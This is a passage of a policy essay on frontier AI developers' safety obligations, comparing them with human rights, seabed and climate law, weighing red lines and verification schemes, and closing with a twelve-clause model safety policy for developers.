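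The International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave more weight to states' means in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. It held that states must take more care as harm becomes more likely and more serious, but it also called a state's capabilities "a key factor". A state that lacks the resources to obtain and act on the science may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures.

The seabed opinion is probably the better guide for AI, because training a frontier model is optional, as mining the seabed is. It makes sense to base each state's climate duties on what it can manage, because every state contributes to climate change and none can simply stop.

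There is also a precedent for companies in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that applies to every business regardless of size. According to the commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 14*, small firms may have simpler policies and more informal procedures, but some can have severe effects on human rights, and these require "corresponding measures regardless of their size". A firm's resources can therefore affect how it organises its work, but they can't excuse weak protection against a severe harm.

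### Who can complain?

People whose state neglects their rights can cite a treaty under which the state owes them duties, but a developer that releases a model in breach of its own policy has usually made no promise to the people the model harms.

Rights law also had a version of this gap for a long time. The Covenant dates from 1966, but individuals could not bring complaints to the UN Committee until 2013. In the meantime, the Committee could still examine states' reports and criticise them. No critic of AI companies has a recognised right to demand a report from them.

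A claim can also reach companies indirectly, through the state. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that people hold a right to life against their government, which must therefore regulate the companies that endanger them. Seabed mining shows how this can work. States accept the treaty duties and then use their own laws to bind the companies they sponsor. ITLOS explained that a state is liable for damage that results from its own failure to take appropriate measures, but not automatically for each breach by its company. No treaty of this kind covers frontier AI.

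*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) disputes the assumption that voluntary commitments cannot be enforced, and argues that frontier developers owe wider duties of care because their models can be dangerous regardless of intended use. A court might, for instance, treat a company's own policy as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. That would help an injured person, but liability mostly applies after the harm is done, and no company could pay damages larger than its assets. It would be better to appoint a claimant beforehand. For example, the company could sign the policy as a contract with an independent trustee who can go to court to stop a breach.

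The legal scholar Yuval Shany raises a concern about over-extending and overloading human rights norms created for very different purposes. His concern is a good reason to borrow only the structure of the rights doctrine. A developer that skips a test has done something dangerous, but calling this a violation of the minimum core of the right to health adds nothing.

### Catching up after a missed target

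A state that misses its vaccination target this year can vaccinate most of the same children next year, although some may die in the meantime. But a developer can't recall stolen model weights, and nobody can undo an engineered pandemic.

Human rights standards for business already treat irreparable harm differently from harm that can be repaired. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, takes its measure of severity from the Guiding Principles. That measure includes whether anyone could restore the people affected to a situation at least as good as before. Companies that have to set priorities should deal first with the most severe impacts and with those that would become irreparable if the response were delayed. The seabed judges held that a state must act on plausible indications of risk even if the scientific evidence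 is insufficient.

These standards show that rights thinking can handle irreversible harm, but only by giving up progressive realization where such harm is possible. A state that vaccinates 70% of its children and adds five percentage points a year may be doing all it should, but a developer that started with 70% of the safeguards its model needed and improved at the same rate would be running an under-protected model for six years.

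Progressive duties still have a place in AI, but a narrower one. They suit work on safeguards that future models will need, such as the research goals in Anthropic's Roadmap. The safeguards for a given danger level have to be ready before a model reaches that level, so if the research is late, the model has to be delayed.

### The choice not to build

Unlike a state, which still has people to govern when it cannot afford clinics, a developer that cannot afford security can choose not to train the model, as the Seoul signatories pledged to do if necessary.

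This difference makes the comparison less accurate, but it makes the fixed duties easier to defend. Under the UN Committee's strict rule of 2000, nothing excuses a failure to meet the core obligations, so a poor state could be in breach through no fault of its own. A developer always has a way to comply, so the strict rule is fairer to AI companies than to the states the Committee wrote it for.

A developer that declines to build a model may lose customers to a careless rival, and withdrawing a model already in use may harm a hospital or power company that depends on it. The harm to users is a good reason to place the strictest check before the training run, when the developer has spent the least and nobody relies on the model yet. The risk of losing customers to a rival is a weaker reason for an exception. At most, the collective-action argument supports keeping careful developers in the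 industry, which excludes any developer running a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

### What should the fixed part contain?

A fixed minimum duty could prohibit certain outcomes, require certain procedures or specify safeguards. Each kind is useful only if outsiders can check it and it will still make sense in a few years.

The best-known proposal for prohibitions is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. By the summer of 2026, more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 recipients of Nobel or Turing prizes, and more than 90 organisations had supported it. The call urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" in place by then. The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It gives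 examples but endorses no specific line, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It wants a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, ways to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it.

The call has political support, but governments have not yet reached agreement and will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026) and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He told the Security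 Council that they needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Prohibitions on uses are the easier kind to state. The campaign's examples include delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, mass surveillance, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Most of these prohibitions bind governments and armies, but a company can adopt them as limits on what it will supply. The campaign cites a case in which a company kept such limits at some cost. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that restricted the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and early in 2026 it refused to drop those limits. An outsider can read a contract term, though secret uses would be much harder to detect.

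Prohibitions on what a model can do are closer to the dangers that frontier safety policies cover, but much harder to apply. One of the campaign's examples would ban the "uncontrolled release" of cyberattack agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. OpenAI released Astra after finding that it had Critical cyber capabilities, but with safeguards, so the dispute would be about whether the safeguards amounted to control. Another would ban systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A developer could meet that condition by giving that authorisation. The campaign cites OpenAI's halt rule as a red line already in operation, although in August the rule did not stop all of OpenAI's work on Astra.

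*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that prohibitions in those jurisdictions mostly concern how people use AI, while the international debate is largely about capabilities. Under the approach debated internationally, developers would have to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities before it reaches the market. The study concludes that negotiators would struggle to find existing national practice to draw on for the gravest dangers.

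Procedures are more widely accepted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most of the frameworks it compares protect whistleblowers, with New York's law and the Seoul commitments as exceptions, and that many also require incident reports. An outsider can easily check whether a report arrived on time, but needs more access to judge the quality of the testing behind it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats regular testing of frontier models as a rule that an international system might verify, but does not necessarily cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies. An auditor might therefore need separate methods to check security.

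Some specified safeguards are much easier to verify than others. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a rule that developers filter agreed dangerous knowledge out of their training data would be moderately easy to follow but harder to verify, since inspectors might have to re-run part of the computation. The paper also describes a stronger arrangement, in which an international body approves a filter for all of a model's inputs and outputs. Secure hardware would certify that the filter was running, and the chips would not work without the certificate. The paper estimates that this would take one to four years to develop. The arrangement could prove that the filter was on, but not that it still worked against the latest attacks.

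| Candidate | Example | Can outsiders check it? | How soon does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | No AI control of nuclear launch | Partly, through contracts and inspections | Slowly |
| Prohibited capability or outcome | No release of a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction | Only with agreed tests and access to the model | The wording lasts, but the tests age quickly |
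| Procedure | Test before release; report a theft of weights within 72 hours | Easily for whether it happened, less easily for how well | Slowly |
| Specified safeguard | An approved filter on all inputs and outputs | Potentially very well, with secure hardware | Quickly, as attackers adapt |

The fixed part should therefore consist mostly of procedures, with a few prohibitions on the developer's own conduct. "Do not run a model without the safeguards its danger level requires" is easier to apply than "do not cause a catastrophe", because an auditor can check it before anything goes wrong. The safeguards themselves should be in a separate list that an outside body revises.

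### Two firms and three rules

Suppose Firm A earns $20 billion a year and has a low-hazard model, while Firm B earns $40 million and has a high-hazard one. Adequate safeguards cost at least $1 million for a low-hazard model and $15 million for a high-hazard one. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | Firm A owes | Firm B owes |
|---|---|---|
| Resource scaling: 2% of revenue | $400 million | $0.8 million |
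| Hazard scaling: the cost of adequate safeguards | $1 million | $15 million |
| The larger of the two | $400 million | $15 million, or it does not build |

Scaling duties only by resources fails badly in this case. Firm A spends 400 times what its model requires, while Firm B, which has the more dangerous model, spends $14.2 million less than its model requires. Scaling duties only by hazard protects the public from both models, but A pays only 0.005% of its revenue.

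Under the combined rule, each firm owes:

duty = the larger of (2% × revenue) and (cost of adequate safeguards)

The 2% matters only for firms above a certain size. At low hazard, safeguards cost $1 million, which is less than 2% of revenue once a firm earns more than $50 million. At high hazard, they cost $15 million, so the threshold is $750 million. Below that, a firm with a high-hazard model always pays more than 2% of its revenue, and B pays 37.5%.

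British safety law offers a test for when a safeguard costs too much that does not depend on the firm's earnings. A firm may refuse a safeguard if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The higher the risk, the higher the ratio of cost to benefit must be before the regulator, HSE, considers the cost grossly disproportionate. For risks to workers, HSE's nuclear division starts from a factor of up to three. If B's $15 million of safeguards prevented an expected $6 million of harm, the ratio would be 2.5, so even on that factor the cost would not excuse B from adopting them. For a risk of mass casualties, the factor should presumably be higher.

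Spending also doesn't prove safety, because Firm B could spend $15 million on safeguards that don't work. Its duty is to have adequate safeguards, and the $15 million is only an estimate of what they cost.

### Is this fair to the small firm?

It is hard on Firm B, which has to give up more than a third of its revenue while Firm A gives up a fiftieth. But the safeguards protect people who have no share in B's profits and did not choose the risk.

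A discount would also be easy to abuse, as the seabed judges recognized. If small firms owed only 2%, A could place its most dangerous project in a company the size of B and cut the bill from $15 million to $0.8 million. Counting the revenue of affiliates, as California does, would cover a subsidiary but perhaps not a nominally independent partner. If B had raised $2 billion from investors, the full $15 million would be only 0.75% of its cash.

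The same problem affects laws that cover only large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. That makes sense for duties about how a whole company behaves, such as protecting its staff. But if the law defines large developers by revenue, B will be exempt, so the law would need a second trigger based on hazard.

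Latecomers from poorer countries have a stronger complaint than B does. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects that developed countries dominate the discussion and raise compliance costs for latecomers, while developing countries bear heavy burdens and have little influence. It proposes that countries' obligations depend partly on their development and technical capacity. Applying this to safeguards on a dangerous model would recreate the loophole that the seabed judges closed. The paper's other proposal, large-scale help with training, regulation and technical standards, suits the problem much better. ITLOS likewise held poor sponsors to the same general duties while stating that developing states should receive "necessary assistance including training".

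The combined rule would probably leave fewer companies building high-hazard models, and there are already few. The EU Code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about five to fifteen providers would have to follow it. Further concentration would give the remaining companies more power over prices and politics, though it might also make a joint slowdown easier to arrange. The size of the effect depends on what safeguards cost, and developers publish very little about that, apart from OpenAI's figure for the compute that monitoring uses. The cost of monitoring grows with use, so it is less of a barrier to a small firm than the cost of a secure facility, which the firm must pay before it has any customers.

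One way to help small firms without weakening protection is to give everyone the same rules. Dean Ball warns in a draft statute that a patchwork of state and local rules impedes competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities". A single set of tests would save B money and leave its model just as safe.

Sharing the expensive parts would help more. Suppose $10 million of B's $15 million pays for a secure computing facility and the rest for filters and monitoring. If B and four other small firms shared a larger, $20 million facility, each would pay $4 million. B's total would fall to $9 million, or 22.5% of its revenue. A government could reduce this further by subsidising the facility or testing models free of charge. The money could come from A, which owes $399 million more than its own safeguards cost. Covering B's costs above 2% of its revenue would take less than 4%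 of that.

Public help has risks. A shared facility would be an attractive target for thieves, and subsidies could encourage more firms to build dangerous models. The help should therefore pay for security and testing, never for training, and B should have it in place before its model becomes dangerous. B is still not allowed to build the model if no help comes.

### A one-page model policy

A developer could adopt the policy below on its own, or a regulator could impose it. ARI (2026) wants the US government to hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum federal standards, and the fixed duties here are one possible version of those standards. METR (2025) has drafted framework text that could supply the detail. It is based on the EU Code and California's SB 53, and it marks which passages derive from each and which come directly from neither.

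Some clauses respond to problems that companies have already had. OpenAI could not have tested Astra's safeguards under a complete halt, so clause 8 allows supervised testing. Clause 11 prevents a developer from relaxing a rule for a model that the rule is about to stop. The numbers are illustrative.

The policy covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model that performs as well as one of these on the auditor's tests.

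*Fixed minimum duties, whatever the model's danger, the developer's resources or its rivals' conduct*

1. The developer tests each new model before wide internal use and again before release. It looks for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control and automation of AI research, and makes a serious effort to bring out the model's full abilities.
2. It publishes the results, the safeguards and the name of the person who approved the decision. An independent auditor sees everything it redacts and may publish conclusions without its consent.
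3. It reports serious incidents to the regulator within 72 hours, including any theft of weights, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. It lets staff report dangers and breaches to the board, the auditor or the regulator, and does not punish them.
5. It can shut down every model it runs, and practises doing so every three months.

*Duties that scale with hazard*

6. An outside standards body defines the danger levels and the tests that safeguards must pass at each one, and revises them every year. The developer's safeguards pass before its model reaches the level.
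7. If the developer cannot show that a model is below a level, it treats the model as having reached it.
8. If the safeguards are missing or fail, the developer stops training and using the model, and secures or deletes the weights. It may continue testing and repairs under the auditor's supervision. It resumes other work only when the auditor confirms that the safeguards pass. Neither cost nor a rival's conduct is an excuse.

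*Duties that scale with resources*

9. The developer spends at least 2% of its revenue on safety. It gives whatever its own models do not need to shared testing, secure facilities and research. Meeting this duty never reduces the others.
10. It sets public goals each year for better safeguards, and the auditor compares its progress with that of developers with similar means.

*Changes and enforcement*

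11. The developer may weaken a duty only after 60 days' public notice, with its reasons, the alternatives it considered and the auditor's opinion. The change does not apply to any model already in training or use, and it expires after a year unless the developer repeats the process.
12. The developer signs this policy as a contract with an independent trustee, who may go to court to stop a breach.
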